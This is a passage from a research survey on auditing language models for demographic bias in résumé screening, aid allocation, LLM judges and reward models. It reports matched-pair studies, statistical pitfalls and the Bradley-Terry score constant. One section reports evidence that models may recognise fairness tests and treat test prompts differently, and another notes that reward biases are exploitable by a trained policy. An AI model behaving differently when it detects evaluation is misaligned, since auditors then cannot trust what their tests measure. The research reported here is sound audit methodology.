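If applicants and employers both use language models, another possible cue is which model wrote the résumé. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025), Jiannan Xu, Gujie Li and Jane Yi Jiang asked GPT-4o and other models, mostly from 2024, to choose between résumés written by people and by models. Each model tended to choose the résumés it had written, even when the researchers controlled for quality. In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to make the shortlist than equally qualified applicants who wrote their own résumés.

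Self-preference is harder to establish than a preference for a name. Changing Emily to Lakisha leaves the rest of the résumé unchanged, but having a model rewrite it may make it clearer or better organised. A judge may therefore pick the rewritten version because it is better, not because a model wrote it.

Using several judges helps separate self-preference from differences in quality. Suppose that model A's version of a résumé beats the human version 80% of the time when A is the judge and 65% when model B is. Both judges prefer A's version, which could be because it is better written. The 15-point difference is better evidence of self-preference, particularly if B also chooses its own versions more often than A does. Even then, the two models may just have different standards of good writing, and each may write to its own. Either way, an applicant who wrote the résumé unaided faces the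 same disadvantage.

Less controlled evidence from commercial tools suggests a similar pattern. Privacy International's *Humanless Resources?* (July 2026) tested two recruitment platforms and found that generic AI-written CVs scored higher than human-written ones, even though the AI-written CVs lacked obvious information. The Irish Times' *What if AI prefers CVs written by AI?* (2026) also reports signs of a preference for AI-written CVs. This evidence concerns AI-written text in general and doesn't show that a model prefers its own writing to another model's.

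Privacy International also found that the same algorithm gave identical CVs different scores on different attempts, so some of the apparent preference in a small test could be noise.

### Large changes behind a small average

Some employers have a language model summarise each résumé for a recruiter or another model to read. In *Bias in the Tails*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) tested whether the applicant's name affects these summaries. They put each of 1,073 synthetic résumés under eight names, covering four racial or ethnic groups and both genders, and collected almost a million summaries from four 2024 models. The first three sentences of each summary had to state facts from the résumé, and the fourth had to explain how the applicant's experience fitted the job.

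On average, the name made almost no difference to the length or tone of the summaries, and the factual sentences stayed accurate. But in a small share of cases, changing the name altered the fourth sentence considerably. For one applicant to a chief executive job, Llama 3.1 8B wrote about "the ability to direct staff" under an Asian woman's name and about "staff management" under a Black man's name. The second phrase implies that the applicant has done the job. A classifier that rates how much initiative a text attributes to someone, on a scale from 0 to 1, scored the first sentence 0.08 and the second 0.90.

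Nghiem and colleagues then asked two judges, GPT-4o-mini and a Gemma model, to rate each applicant's fit for the job from 1 to 10. They compared every pair of names on the same résumé and counted how often one name reached a cutoff of six and the other didn't. These are the results with the summaries that Gemma had written:

| What the judge read | Pairs with different outcomes, GPT-4o-mini | Pairs with different outcomes, Gemma |
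|---|---|---|
| The original résumé | 5.6% | 2.9% |
| Only the evaluative sentence | 8.8% | 10.2% |
| The whole summary | 4.4% | 4.4% |

Some racial groups consistently scored higher than others when the judges read the original résumés. With only the evaluative sentence to read, GPT-4o-mini showed no significant difference between groups, and Gemma showed a negligible one. Yet changing the name changed the outcome more often, which a standard audit of group averages would have missed.

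The names may not have caused most of these changes. Nghiem and colleagues also generated each summary twice under the same name. In 72% to 88% of the cases where changing the name led to an unusually large change in wording, repeating the request with the same name did too. The models therefore seem to describe most of the affected résumés inconsistently whatever the name. Names still had some effect, since swaps between racial groups usually caused large changes more often than swaps within a group.

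An applicant who is rejected because the model happened to write an unfavorable summary has reason to complain, but this is mostly arbitrariness rather than discrimination against a group. Nghiem and colleagues suggest that employers generate each summary twice and have a person review the résumé if the two versions differ a lot. This check is inexpensive and doesn't require knowing anyone's race.

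### Can the screener judge qualifications?

A screener that gives everyone the same score will pass any test for bias, so in *Fairness Is Not Enough*, Webster (2025) also tested for competence. He used the free tiers of eight AI platforms available in mid-2025. Some had both a fast mode and a slower reasoning mode, so he tested thirteen versions in all.

The bias test used three résumés, for a finance director, a human resources manager and a senior fraud executive. Experienced recruiters had confirmed that the first candidate was strong for the job, the second moderate and the third weak. Webster sent each résumé under 18 names and with the name removed, and asked for a rating from 1 to 100.

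Adding a name raised some scores and lowered others. Claude Sonnet 4 rated the finance and human resources candidates about three to six points higher when they had names, whatever race or gender the names suggested. Gemini 2.5 Flash rated the weak fraud candidate 8 to 24 points lower with every group of names than with no name. Comparing only Black with White names would have missed much of this, because the main effect came from having a name at all. The audit used three résumés and three names for each combination of race and gender, so these results are weak evidence of how the platforms would treat other applicants.

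Grok 3 looked like one of the fairest models because changing the group of names didn't change its average rating for either the finance or the human resources candidate. Webster then removed the names and sent the same résumés for the wrong jobs. For the human resources job, GPT-4o gave the human resources candidate 83, the fraud candidate 61 and the finance candidate 24. Grok 3 gave them 92, 92 and 89. The match between the résumé and the job explained 79% of the variation in GPT-4o's ratings and none of the variation in Grok 3's.

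Webster also wrote two résumés for service workers with no experience in finance and submitted them for the finance director job. One was well written. The other used financial terms absurdly, for example in a claim about overhearing conversations about working capital. Grok 3 gave the well-written résumé a score of 15 and the absurd one 92. Le Chat's slower version gave them 10 and 89.5. GPT-4o rated both low and described the second as satirical or incoherent.

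Grok 3 did not give everyone the same score. It seems to have scored résumés only on their business vocabulary, and since every version of a résumé contained the same vocabulary, changing the name did not change the score. Webster calls this an "illusion of neutrality". Some newer models respond to qualifications, but a test of competence needs to examine their decisions as well as their scores. In the study by Roy and colleagues, MiniMax-M3 gave weaker résumés lower scores but still shortlisted them all.

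The test is simple to add to any audit. Before interpreting a gap of zero, an auditor can swap the job descriptions and check that the ratings fall.

### What happens to real applicants

Gao and colleagues report that in June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that the software company Workday must face class-action claims that its screening tools discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers. Such a case concerns what happened to real people, whose applications differ in more than their names.

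*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) studied a screening system at that level, using records from pymetrics, a company that screened about 4.2 million applications for 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. Applicants play online games meant to measure traits such as planning ability and willingness to take risks, and a separate model for each type of job compares their play with that of current employees. The system is not a language model and doesn't read résumés. The study also isn't a matched-pair audit, because it compares groups of real applicants who may have played differently.

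American regulators use the four-fifths rule to look for disparate impact. They divide each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate, and may investigate if the ratio is below 0.8 and the difference is statistically significant. Across all jobs, pymetrics recommended 58.3% of White applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The ratios are 0.91 for Asian applicants and 0.90 for Black applicants, so the system passes. An earlier analysis by pymetrics researchers also combined all the jobs and reached the same conclusion.

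Combining results across jobs can hide a problem in some of them. Suppose that two jobs each attract 100 White and 100 Black applicants. The model for the first job recommends 60 White and 42 Black applicants, a ratio of 0.70, and the model for the second recommends 60 of each. Together, they recommend 120 White and 102 Black applicants, a ratio of 0.85, so the first model's failure no longer shows.

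Bommasani and colleagues therefore tested each job separately, correcting for the large number of tests. Among jobs with enough applicants who had reported their race, 10.6% failed the rule for Black applicants and 5.3% for Asian applicants. These jobs received 25.9% of all applications from Black applicants and 14.7% of those from Asian applicants. If the models for these jobs had recommended every group at the highest group's rate, another 11,513 applications from Black applicants and 29,320 from Asian applicants would have gone forward. The true numbers are probably higher, because most applicants didn't report their race.

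A name-swap audit of this system would find no gap, because the models never receive names, only data on how people play the games. The records can't show why the groups' results differ. An employer could defend a gap by showing that the games predict performance at work, but neither kind of study tests whether they do.

The records also cover many employers that relied on one vendor. Of the people who applied for ten jobs, 4% were recommended for none of them, more than would be expected if the ten decisions were independent. This is partly because pymetrics reused an applicant's game results for 330 days, so a poor session could count against someone in many applications. When Bommasani and colleagues ran the same analysis on the data from the Fortune 500 experiment, the number of applicants rejected everywhere was about what independent decisions would produce.

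Applying for more jobs reduces an applicant's risk of being rejected everywhere, but more slowly than it would if employers decided independently. When 495 of the models assessed 939 real applicants, every applicant got a recommendation from at least 52 of them. To bring the risk of rejection everywhere below 0.1%, an applicant would need to apply for about 25 jobs that similar people apply for, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent.

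## Does the way an audit asks decide what it finds?

Audits of similar models disagree about which groups the models favour, and some models favour women when choosing a candidate but men when setting a salary. One possible reason is the audit's format, which determines whether the model gives a rating, a yes-or-no decision, a ranking or a sum of money. Most audits differ in so many other ways that comparing them can't show how much the format matters. Two studies from 2026 deliberately varied the format and reached different conclusions.

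### Requests for aid

*FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) asked 14 models to judge 600 requests for help with medical bills, rent or education. Lukk wrote 75 appeals by hand, using real crowdfunding campaigns as a guide, and varied the name on each to suggest one of four racial groups and one of two genders. The models rated single requests from 1 to 5, ranked several requests by priority, and divided $10,000 among several claimants.

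In single ratings, the models favoured minorities. Black claimants scored 0.09 points higher than White claimants, Hispanic claimants 0.06 and Asian claimants 0.05. In rankings, Asian claimants came 0.067 places behind White claimants. Hispanic claimants came 0.044 places behind, which could be chance, and Black claimants did about as well as White claimants. The direction clearly reversed only for Asian claimants, and the effects are tiny. A gap of 0.067 places equals dropping one place in about one ranking out of fifteen.

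The money task gave a more striking result. In a transparent audit, the requests in a prompt are identical apart from the names. The median model gave every claimant the same amount in every transparent race prompt. Grok 4.20 was the main exception, splitting the money equally only about a third of the time. In a disguised audit, each name comes with a different story, so no single prompt looks like a test. The median model then split the money equally in only 2% of the race prompts and 28% of the gender prompts. The average gap between White and other claimants rose from $36 in transparent prompts to $121 in disguised ones, and the gap between men and women rose from $25 to $102. The $121 gap is about 5% of an equal share, which is $2,500 for each of four claimants.

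### How balanced squares isolate the name

If one claimant faces eviction and another needs a car repair, a difference in money may come from their stories. Lukk dealt with this by rotating names, stories and positions in a balanced square:

| | Listed first | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | White, story 1 | Black, story 2 | Hispanic, story 3 | Asian, story 4 |
| Prompt 2 | Black, story 3 | White, story 4 | Asian, story 1 | Hispanic, story 2 |
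| Prompt 3 | Hispanic, story 4 | Asian, story 3 | White, story 2 | Black, story 1 |
| Prompt 4 | Asian, story 2 | Hispanic, story 1 | Black, story 4 | White, story 3 |

Over the four prompts, each group has each story once and each position once. Suppose that

amount = base + story effect + position effect + group effect

Each group's average then includes the same four story effects and the same four position effects, so subtracting one group's average from another's leaves only the difference between the group effects. For example, if story 2 attracts an extra $800, every group receives that $800 exactly once.

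This works only if the effects are additive. If story 2 did especially well when listed first, the extra money would go to the Asian claimant, because only that claimant has that combination. Lukk reduced this risk by shuffling the groups and stories separately for medical, rent and education requests.

The comparison between $36 and $121 has another weakness. Both figures average the size of each model's gap and ignore its direction, so chance would push the average above zero even if no model were biased. If the amounts still varied by $500 per claimant after accounting for story and position, chance alone would produce an average gap of about $50 over the 120 disguised race prompts each model received. Equal splitting removes this random variation along with any bias, so some of the increase from $36 to $121 may be noise.

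Morla and colleagues made a related mistake in a draft of their own benchmark. They found that scores for six demographic groups spread about 2.4 times as widely as scores from two repeated runs, and took this as evidence of substantial disparity. They later proved that, with normally distributed noise and no bias, the expected ratio is about 2.25, because six scores usually span a wider range than two.

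### The same question in hiring, lending and triage

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested whether Lukk's reversal also occurs in hiring, lending and medical triage. They sent 40,726 requests to three commercial models (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.1 Pro) and two open ones (Qwen3.5-397B and Kimi K3). They took twelve base documents for each domain from Morla and colleagues and used Lukk's 40 names. The models rated single applications, gave yes-or-no decisions and ranked sets of four.

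Vohra and Ravikiran planned 36 comparisons, covering three domains, three formats and four contrasts (Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants against White ones, and women against men). None remained significant after correction for multiple testing.

The 36 effects were not necessarily all zero, and a small advantage in ratings for Black-named applicants may well be real. They received ratings 0.047 points higher than White-named applicants in hiring and 0.045 points higher in lending, about half the advantage that Lukk found. The lending result has a p-value of about 0.003, which would look convincing if it were the only test, but the strongest of 36 results needs a p-value of about 0.0014 to pass the correction by itself. In the disguised hiring rankings, Black applicants came 0.03 places ahead, with a confidence interval from −0.15 to +0.20, which is too wide to exclude a penalty of the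 size Lukk reported.

### Could the study have detected a bias?

Vohra and Ravikiran checked their analysis with planted disparities. They added biases of known size to the triage rankings and looked at how much of each the analysis recovered:

| Planted | Recovered | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.03 | −0.12 to 0.17 |
| 0.10 | 0.08 | −0.07 to 0.22 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.14 to 0.25 |
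| 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.33 to 0.62 |

The estimates follow the planted sizes, but the analysis can't reliably distinguish the two smallest from zero, and the dispute with Lukk is about effects that small. A planted disparity also tests only the statistics, so it can't show whether the prompt would bring out a bias that the model has.

An equivalence test addresses the size of the effect more directly. The auditor fixes a margin and concludes that the effect is smaller than the margin if the whole 90% confidence interval lies within it. Vohra and Ravikiran used Lukk's published effects as margins, which were 0.090 points for ratings and 0.067 places for rankings. The hiring ratings passed, with an interval that reached 0.084. The hiring rankings failed at first, because the interval reached 0.174. After seeing that result, the researchers collected 600 more disguised rankings from each model, and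 they disclosed that they had done so. The combined interval ran from about −0.04 to +0.05 and passed.

In lending and triage, the ratings also rule out an effect as large as Lukk's, but the rankings don't. The smallest ranking effects the study could reliably detect there were 0.132 and 0.232 places, so it could have missed a penalty of 0.067.

Even the hiring result is narrow. Vohra and Ravikiran's equivalence test compared Black with White applicants, so it excluded a penalty on Black applicants, but Lukk had found no ranking penalty on Black claimants. Lukk's 0.067 was a penalty on Asian claimants. Vohra and Ravikiran's planned comparisons included Asian applicants and found no reversal, but they were much less precise.

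### What remains of Lukk's result

The instructions also differed, in that Vohra and Ravikiran told the models they could give applicants equal ranks, while Lukk's instructions did not offer that option. A model that has to put identical requests in order must base the order on something, perhaps their position or the names. A preference too weak to affect a ranking that allows ties might appear in one that doesn't. Vohra and Ravikiran acknowledge that they tested the reversal only for rankings that allow ties.

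Forced ordering probably doesn't explain all of Lukk's result, though. Some models gave ties despite the ban, in 6.8% of the transparent race prompts, and Lukk treated those answers as invalid. Including them only reduces the penalty on Asian claimants from 0.067 to 0.065 places. Vohra and Ravikiran used Lukk's data to recalculate the penalty separately for each type of prompt, and found 0.050 places in transparent prompts and 0.075 in disguised ones. Models almost never tie requests with different stories, even when ties are allowed, so the ban should matter least in the disguised prompts, where the penalty was larger.

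The aid requests themselves may matter more. Vohra and Ravikiran gave Lukk's original requests to their five models and got effects in the same directions, but neither was distinguishable from zero. Lukk's reversal is best treated as a small effect found in one set of materials. The later study neither overturned it nor extended it to hiring.

### Position and wording

In Vohra and Ravikiran's disguised rankings, being listed first raised an applicant by 0.11 ranks, or 0.094 standard deviations, compared with 0.049 standard deviations for the largest demographic effect. The difference between the two effects could be due to chance, so the paper's title suggests a clearer contrast than the results support.

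Position matters far more for some systems. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass*, studied models built or prompted to pick from a fixed set of answers, such as models that route customer requests. Swapping two options changed between 0% and 72.6% of choices, depending on the model. The share was mostly below 10% for models that scored the options directly, and highest for general models prompted to answer with a letter.

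If an audit always listed one group first, a judge's preference for the first position would look like a preference for that group. An auditor can remove the average effect of position by showing every pair in both orders or rotating longer lists. Showing each pair once in a random order also works on average but leaves more noise.

Vohra and Ravikiran found that a mistake in their own design had made wording seem to have a large effect too. Under the original instruction, Black-named applicants averaged 3.20 points and White-named applicants 3.15. Under a reworded version, the averages were 3.01 and 3.43. But the schedule for the reworded test had paired each application with only some of the names, and the Black names had landed on weaker applications, which had already scored 0.43 points lower under the original wording. When the researchers compared the groups on the same applications,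 the effect of the wording almost vanished, and a new test with evenly distributed names confirmed this. Anyone who runs an audit on a subset of the documents should check that each group's names still appear on the same documents.

### Do models recognise the test?

Models may treat groups equally in transparent prompts because they recognise a test for bias. To find out, Vohra and Ravikiran opened a new session, showed each model a request it had received earlier, and asked what the request was for. They asked in two ways, once with a list of five possible purposes and once as an open question. The table shows how often the models identified a fairness test:

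| Content of the ranking prompt | Chosen from a list | In the model's own words |
|---|---|---|
| Same application, names from different racial groups | 100% | 89% |
| Same application, different hobby or neighbourhood | 100% | 89% |
| Different applications, names from different racial groups | 70% | 2% |
| Different applications, names from one group | 74% | 5% |

When choosing from the list, the models labeled most disguised audits as fairness tests. The list itself probably suggested that answer, because they chose it slightly more often for prompts with no demographic contrast at all. In their own words, they almost never described a disguised prompt as a fairness test. That result also has a weakness, because the researchers classified the open answers with a keyword rule they hadn't validated.

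These answers also don't settle why models treat identical applications equally. Lukk suggested that the models might detect the audit, but also that they might be right to treat equal claims equally. In Lukk's study, they rarely split money equally when the claimants had different causes of need, but people often consider the cause of need relevant, so this may not show special caution about race and gender. The hobby test is a better comparison, and Vohra and Ravikiran's models gave equal ranks there as consistently as they did for race. The models also called the hobby prompts fairness tests, however, so the equal ranks could reflect either recognition of a test or ordinary equal treatment.

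A model's description of a prompt may not match the information about that prompt in its internal activity. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple classifier reading the internal activity of six open models could partly distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones. This shows that the information is present in the models, but not that it changes a hiring decision.

A model's behaviour can change without the model being aware of a test. In *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task*, Gao and Kreiss (2025) gave short prompts about a person's appearance to six open models from 2023 and 2024, and varied whether the prompts mentioned gender or contained an explicit instruction. The models used "they" more often and "he" less often when the prompts looked more like a bias test. Gao and Kreiss point out that the models could have learned this from the kinds of text in which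 such questions appear.

### A more realistic prompt

An audit that uses simple prompts can also miss a bias. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave models real résumés under different names and asked whether to interview the candidates for IT jobs. Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias, ranging from a short legal reminder to a long statement of fairness principles. With simple prompts, the racial and gender gaps were close to zero.

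The researchers then added a company's name, its location and text about its culture from its careers page. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash selected Black candidates for interviews 6 to 9 percentage points more often than White ones when the details were about Meta. Across all the models and settings, the average gaps reached 12 points. The gaps consistently favoured Black and female candidates, as did most of the newer models in the audit by Gao and colleagues. Removing Meta's language about diversity made little difference, and details about Palantir also produced gaps in the same direction.

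Part of the increase may come from stricter screening. Mistral Small 24B, released in January 2025, accepted 87% of candidates in the simple setting and 40% in the realistic one, while its racial gap rose from 2 to 11 points. As with employers, the same preference produces a larger gap when the acceptance rate is near one half. Converted into standard deviations, assuming equal spread, the gap grew about threefold, from about 0.09 to 0.29, compared with about fivefold in percentage points. The added context therefore seems to have strengthened the preference as well as lowering the acceptance rate.

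Asking for brief reasoning before the verdict removed the racial gap in the three commercial models, but the gap returned when the prompt also limited acceptances to the top 10% of candidates. That test used Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead of Claude 4 Sonnet, because Claude 4 Sonnet rejected nearly everyone. Karvonen and Marks also examined Claude 4 Sonnet's written reasoning for 63 résumés on which its decision had changed with the candidate's identity, and found no mention of race or gender.

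*Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) also found that instructions can fail. In a Japanese hiring audit, five models still favoured women after an explicit instruction to ignore the candidate's name and gender. Vohra and Ravikiran used minimal prompts with no company details, so their results don't show whether the newest models would pass Karvonen and Marks's test.

### Judges that both score and compare

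AI developers use judges both to score single answers and to choose between two. *The Comparative Trap* (Jeong, Park and colleagues, 2024) found that direct comparison amplified judges' preferences for long and authoritative-sounding answers.

Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, measured the difference with four Llama and Qwen judges from 2024. They took the answer a judge had ranked lower and rewrote it to sound more assertive, more elaborate or more flattering, trying to keep its content the same. This reversed the judge's preference in about 35% of direct comparisons but only 9% of cases where the judge scored the answers separately.

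Separate scores responded to quality, which suggests that they don't look more reliable just because they rarely change. When Tripathi and colleagues made the worse answer sound more assertive, the two larger judges still usually gave the better answer a higher score, while their direct comparisons became much less accurate. When two answers followed the instructions equally well, the judges gave them the same score 85% to 93% of the time, but declared a tie in only 2% to 7% of direct comparisons, although the prompt allowed ties.

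A forced choice can also create a preference where the judge scores two answers almost equally. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini judge 29 pairs of good answers, 50 times each. The average scores within a pair differed by only 0.19 and 0.36 points out of 10, but the judges still picked winners. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts disagreed with the judge's own majority choice for that pair. A developer who collected one verdict per pair would record some of these near-ties as clear preferences.

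Switching to separate scores doesn't necessarily solve this, because developers often turn the scores back into preferences. Suppose a judge gives fractional scores, and naming a famous hospital adds 0.05 points. An audit of the scores would find a trivial-looking gap. But if 20% of the pairs would otherwise tie, and one answer in each of those pairs names the hospital, that answer would win all of those pairs. Recording small score differences as ties would prevent this. An auditor should therefore test the complete procedure that produces the preference data, including the rule for ties.

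Choosing a judge because it did well in someone else's audit is also risky. Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026) ran ten bias tests on ten recent models in *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking*. Eight of the tests detected gender bias, but they agreed no more than chance would predict on which models were most biased. In most of the tests that forced a decision, the models favoured women, while their free writing followed traditional stereotypes. The tests had only 12 to 40 items each, so noise explains some of the disagreement. But the rankings still didn't agree when the researchers used six weaker models with larger differences in ability, which suggests that the tests measure different things.

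## What can a matched pair show about a reward model?

In a résumé audit, the name appears in the document that the model judges. A reward model reads a user's prompt and a response, then scores the response, and the cue can be in either text. A prompt-side swap changes the cue in the prompt and keeps the response the same, for example by replacing "I'm a woman with $5,000 to invest" with "I'm a man with $5,000 to invest". A response-side swap keeps the prompt the same and changes the cue in the response, for example by crediting the same advice to Emily Walsh or to Lakisha Washington.

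The cue can also be in a document that the user pastes into the prompt, such as a résumé followed by the question "Should we interview this applicant?" This is still a prompt-side swap, because the reward model scores the answer, not the résumé. To find out whether the name matters, an auditor would have the model score the answers "yes" and "no" under each name, then check whether the difference between the two scores changes with the name.

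A swap in the prompt needs different analysis from a swap in a response, because both responses in a preference record normally answer the same prompt. If the user mentions being a woman in the prompt, that can't by itself favour either response. It affects the record only if it changes which response wins, perhaps because an annotator thinks women want simpler explanations. A cue inside one response can favour that response directly.

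### The constant that training leaves open

The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two scores, and so does the loss that training minimises. For a prompt x with a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻, it is

loss = −log sigmoid(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

Adding a constant c(x) to every score under this prompt therefore leaves the loss unchanged, and the constant can differ between prompts. A reward model that scored every answer to the woman ten points lower would fit the preference data as well as one that didn't.

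Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) prove in *Direct Preference Optimization* that the constant doesn't affect the ideal result of the next stage either. Two reward functions that differ only by a constant for each prompt lead to the same best policy under the usual objective, which is to earn high scores without drifting too far from the starting model. This makes sense because the policy controls only the answer, and the constant is the same for every answer to a given user's prompt.

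In practice, the constant isn't random, because one network computes all the scores, and its starting weights and the wording that prompts share determine the constant's value. But nothing in the preference data checks that value. Rafailov and colleagues note that earlier projects shifted the scores to average zero for each prompt, which fixes the constant by convention. Evidence for its value would have to come from comparisons between answers to different prompts, which ordinary preference data don't include. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) points out that the theory allows such comparisons and argues that they can improve the quality of annotations.

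A raw gap between two prompts can still do harm if a developer pools answers to many prompts and keeps only those that score above a single cutoff. A lower constant for women's prompts would then remove more of those prompts from the training set.

### The difference of differences

An auditor can remove the constant by scoring at least two responses under each prompt. Here are invented scores for two answers to the question about investing $5,000:

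| | Detailed answer | Simple answer | Detailed minus simple |
|---|---|---|---|
| User mentions being a man | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| User mentions being a woman | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.4 |

Both answers score lower when the user is a woman, but this could be due to the constant alone. Adding five points to every score in the second row would make both answers score higher for the woman, and the model would fit its training data just as well. The last column wouldn't change. The quantity to report is therefore the difference between its two entries:

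[r(man, detailed) − r(man, simple)] − [r(woman, detailed) − r(woman, simple)] = 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4

Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a lead of 0.8 gives the detailed answer a 69% chance of winning, and a lead of 0.4 gives it a 60% chance. The reward model therefore favours the detailed answer less strongly when the user is a woman. If the simple answer had scored 0.6 for the woman, both answers would have dropped by 0.6 and the difference of differences would be zero. The raw gap would then not be evidence of a bias that training could pass on.

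The result applies only to the answers the auditor compared. Gender might change the reward model's preference between detailed and simple answers but not between polite and rude ones. With many answers, an auditor can subtract each prompt's average score from the scores of its answers, then see which answers still score differently between the two prompts.

Even a real difference of differences may not affect training. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common training algorithm, samples several answers to each prompt and standardises each answer's score by subtracting the group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. If the group for the investment question contained only the two answers in the table, their standardised scores would be the same for both users, because the detailed answer scores higher in both cases. In a larger group, the user's identity can still affect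 training if it changes the order of the answers' scores or their relative spacing.

### Raw gaps reported as bias

Harry, Ngong and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas*, had GPT-4o write one answer to each of 127 questions. Three reward models then scored the answers with and without a description of the user. Describing the user as distressed and vulnerable raised the scores from one model, ArmoRM, by 0.76 standard deviations and lowered those from another, made by Skywork, by 1.12. Harry and colleagues conclude that training with ArmoRM would teach a policy to prioritise vulnerable users, and that training with the Skywork model would do the opposite.

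That conclusion doesn't follow, because with only one answer per question there is no difference of differences to calculate, and the opposite signs could be two arbitrary constants. The Skywork model's scores also fell by 1.02 standard deviations when the user was described as driven and assertive, so most of the drop for the distressed user may come from adding any description at all. A lower score for the distressed user could also be correct, since GPT-4o wrote its answers without knowing about the distress, and the paper argues that an anxious user may need reassurance.

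The constant causes a different problem in Song, Yao and colleagues (2025), *Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All*. They wanted a test that works even when different groups ask different questions, which matched pairs can't do. They collected 2,000 paper abstracts from each of eight academic fields and had eight reward models score each abstract as a response to a prompt asking for an abstract with that paper's title. Average scores differed significantly between fields in every model, which they call group unfairness. But each title made a separate prompt with its own undetermined constant, so the differences between fields could come from the constants.

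They also found that the two highest-ranked reward models were the fairest, using a measure that divides the largest gap between fields by the overall average score. Adding a constant to every score changes this measure. If the field averages run from 1 to 2 and the overall average is 1.5, the measure is 67%. Adding ten points to every score lowers it to 9%. One of the eight models got −112% because its average score was below zero.

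*Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* (Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026) defines fairness through probabilities. Each probability compares two responses to the same prompt, so the constant cancels. One of the paper's criteria requires the average probability that the reward model gives to the response people preferred to be equal across groups. This criterion doesn't need matched prompts, but without them a gap between groups could arise because one group asked harder questions.

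### The same answer for a Black or a White user

Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) made the most careful prompt-side measurement, in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*. They built pairs of prompts that differed only in whether they described someone as Black or White, or as female or male. A small language model wrote 16 responses to each prompt. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, a reward model from 2025, then scored each response under both versions of the prompt. The researchers used only prompts where they thought identity should make no difference, and excluded responses that contained the swapped words.

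| | White minus Black prompt | Male minus female prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Average difference in score | +0.243 | +0.236 |
| Average size of the difference, ignoring direction | 0.508 | 0.437 |
| Comparisons in which the White or male prompt scored higher | 69.0% | 73.8% |
| Average difference, responses written for the White or male prompt | +0.331 | +0.379 |
| Average difference, responses written for the Black or female prompt | +0.153 | +0.088 |

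The first row shows a raw gap between prompts. It looks like a bias in favour of White and male users, but Demir and colleagues point out that a constant preference of this kind has no effect on GRPO.

The last two rows contain the useful result. Responses written for the White user gained 0.331 from the White prompt, while those written for the Black user gained 0.153. These gains would be equal if the swap only added a constant. The difference of differences is 0.178 for race, and the same calculation gives 0.291 for gender. The reward model therefore gives responses a bonus under the prompt they were written for. Demir and colleagues divide the difference equally between the two prompts, which makes the bonus about 0.09 for race and 0.15 for gender. The equal division is a convention, because the scores can't show whether one prompt raises its own responses or the other lowers them.

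These bonuses are small. If two responses would otherwise tie, a lead of 0.09 gives the favoured one a 52% chance of winning, and a lead of 0.15 gives it 54%. They could still matter because training applies them many times, and in the researchers' training runs the responses to the two groups did become more different.

The bonus may also have an explanation other than bias. The filter for race looked only for the words "black" and "white", so it would have kept a response that mentioned African American savings groups. That response would naturally fit the Black prompt better. The table has no confidence intervals, and the 16 responses to a prompt are not independent.

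### When should identity matter?

A difference of differences shows that identity changes which answer the reward model favours, but sometimes it should. A man and a woman who ask which cancer screenings they need should get different answers, so a reward model that ranked the answers identically for both would be wrong.

Demir and colleagues therefore sorted their 2,582 pairs of prompts into three classes:

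| Class | Pairs | What a good pair of responses looks like | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invariant | 1,737 | Same advice, depth and tone | Cooking instructions |
| Dependent | 379 | Different content | Notable female or male filmmakers |
| Agnostic | 466 | Either approach is acceptable | Advice before a blind date |

A pair counts as dependent if one version is factually impossible, if the answer must list different people, if identity changes a health or risk assessment, or if the user wants a resource that differs between groups. One language model wrote the pairs, and another labelled them using a policy that the researchers developed with experts.

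The labels involve moral judgements, as Demir and colleagues acknowledge. They treat a question about long-term saving as invariant to whether the user is Black or White. One could reasonably reply that a Black saver might want to hear about programmes for Black households, which would make the question agnostic or even dependent. Health questions are also hard to classify. The labelling model labelled 77% of the pairs from a medical dataset invariant, and a doctor might disagree about some of them. If some of the invariant labels are wrong, part of the bonus in the previous table is appropriate adaptation.

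Choi and colleagues decide which attributes may affect a response, instead of deciding prompt by prompt. In their example of an educational chatbot, advice may depend on a student's age but not on the student's gender. This rule is simpler to apply, but it works poorly for an attribute such as sex, which is irrelevant to cooking and often essential in medicine. Sorting by prompt handles such attributes better, although someone then has to justify the label given to each prompt.

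### Putting the cue in the response

With a response-side swap, both versions answer the same prompt, so the prompt-dependent constant cancels and the auditor can compare the two scores directly. Response-side bias is also the easiest for a policy to exploit, because the policy controls whether the surgeon in a story is a man or a woman but not the user's gender.

*Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models* (Kumar, He and colleagues, 2025) tested reward models for bias by adding a short prefix, such as "I am a woman." or "I am a man.", to the start of responses. The researchers trained their own reward models on public preference data, including questions and answers from a legal advice forum on Reddit, where upvotes showed which of two answers readers preferred. For each pair of prefixes, p₁ and p₂, they took two measurements.

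Auto-influence puts both prefixes on the same answer and counts how often p₁ wins:

auto-influence = share of answers a for which (p₁ + a) beats (p₂ + a) − 0.5

A value of zero means that neither prefix has an advantage, and 0.5 means that p₁ always wins. Cross-influence uses two different answers, one better than the other, and measures how the prefixes change the reward model's accuracy:

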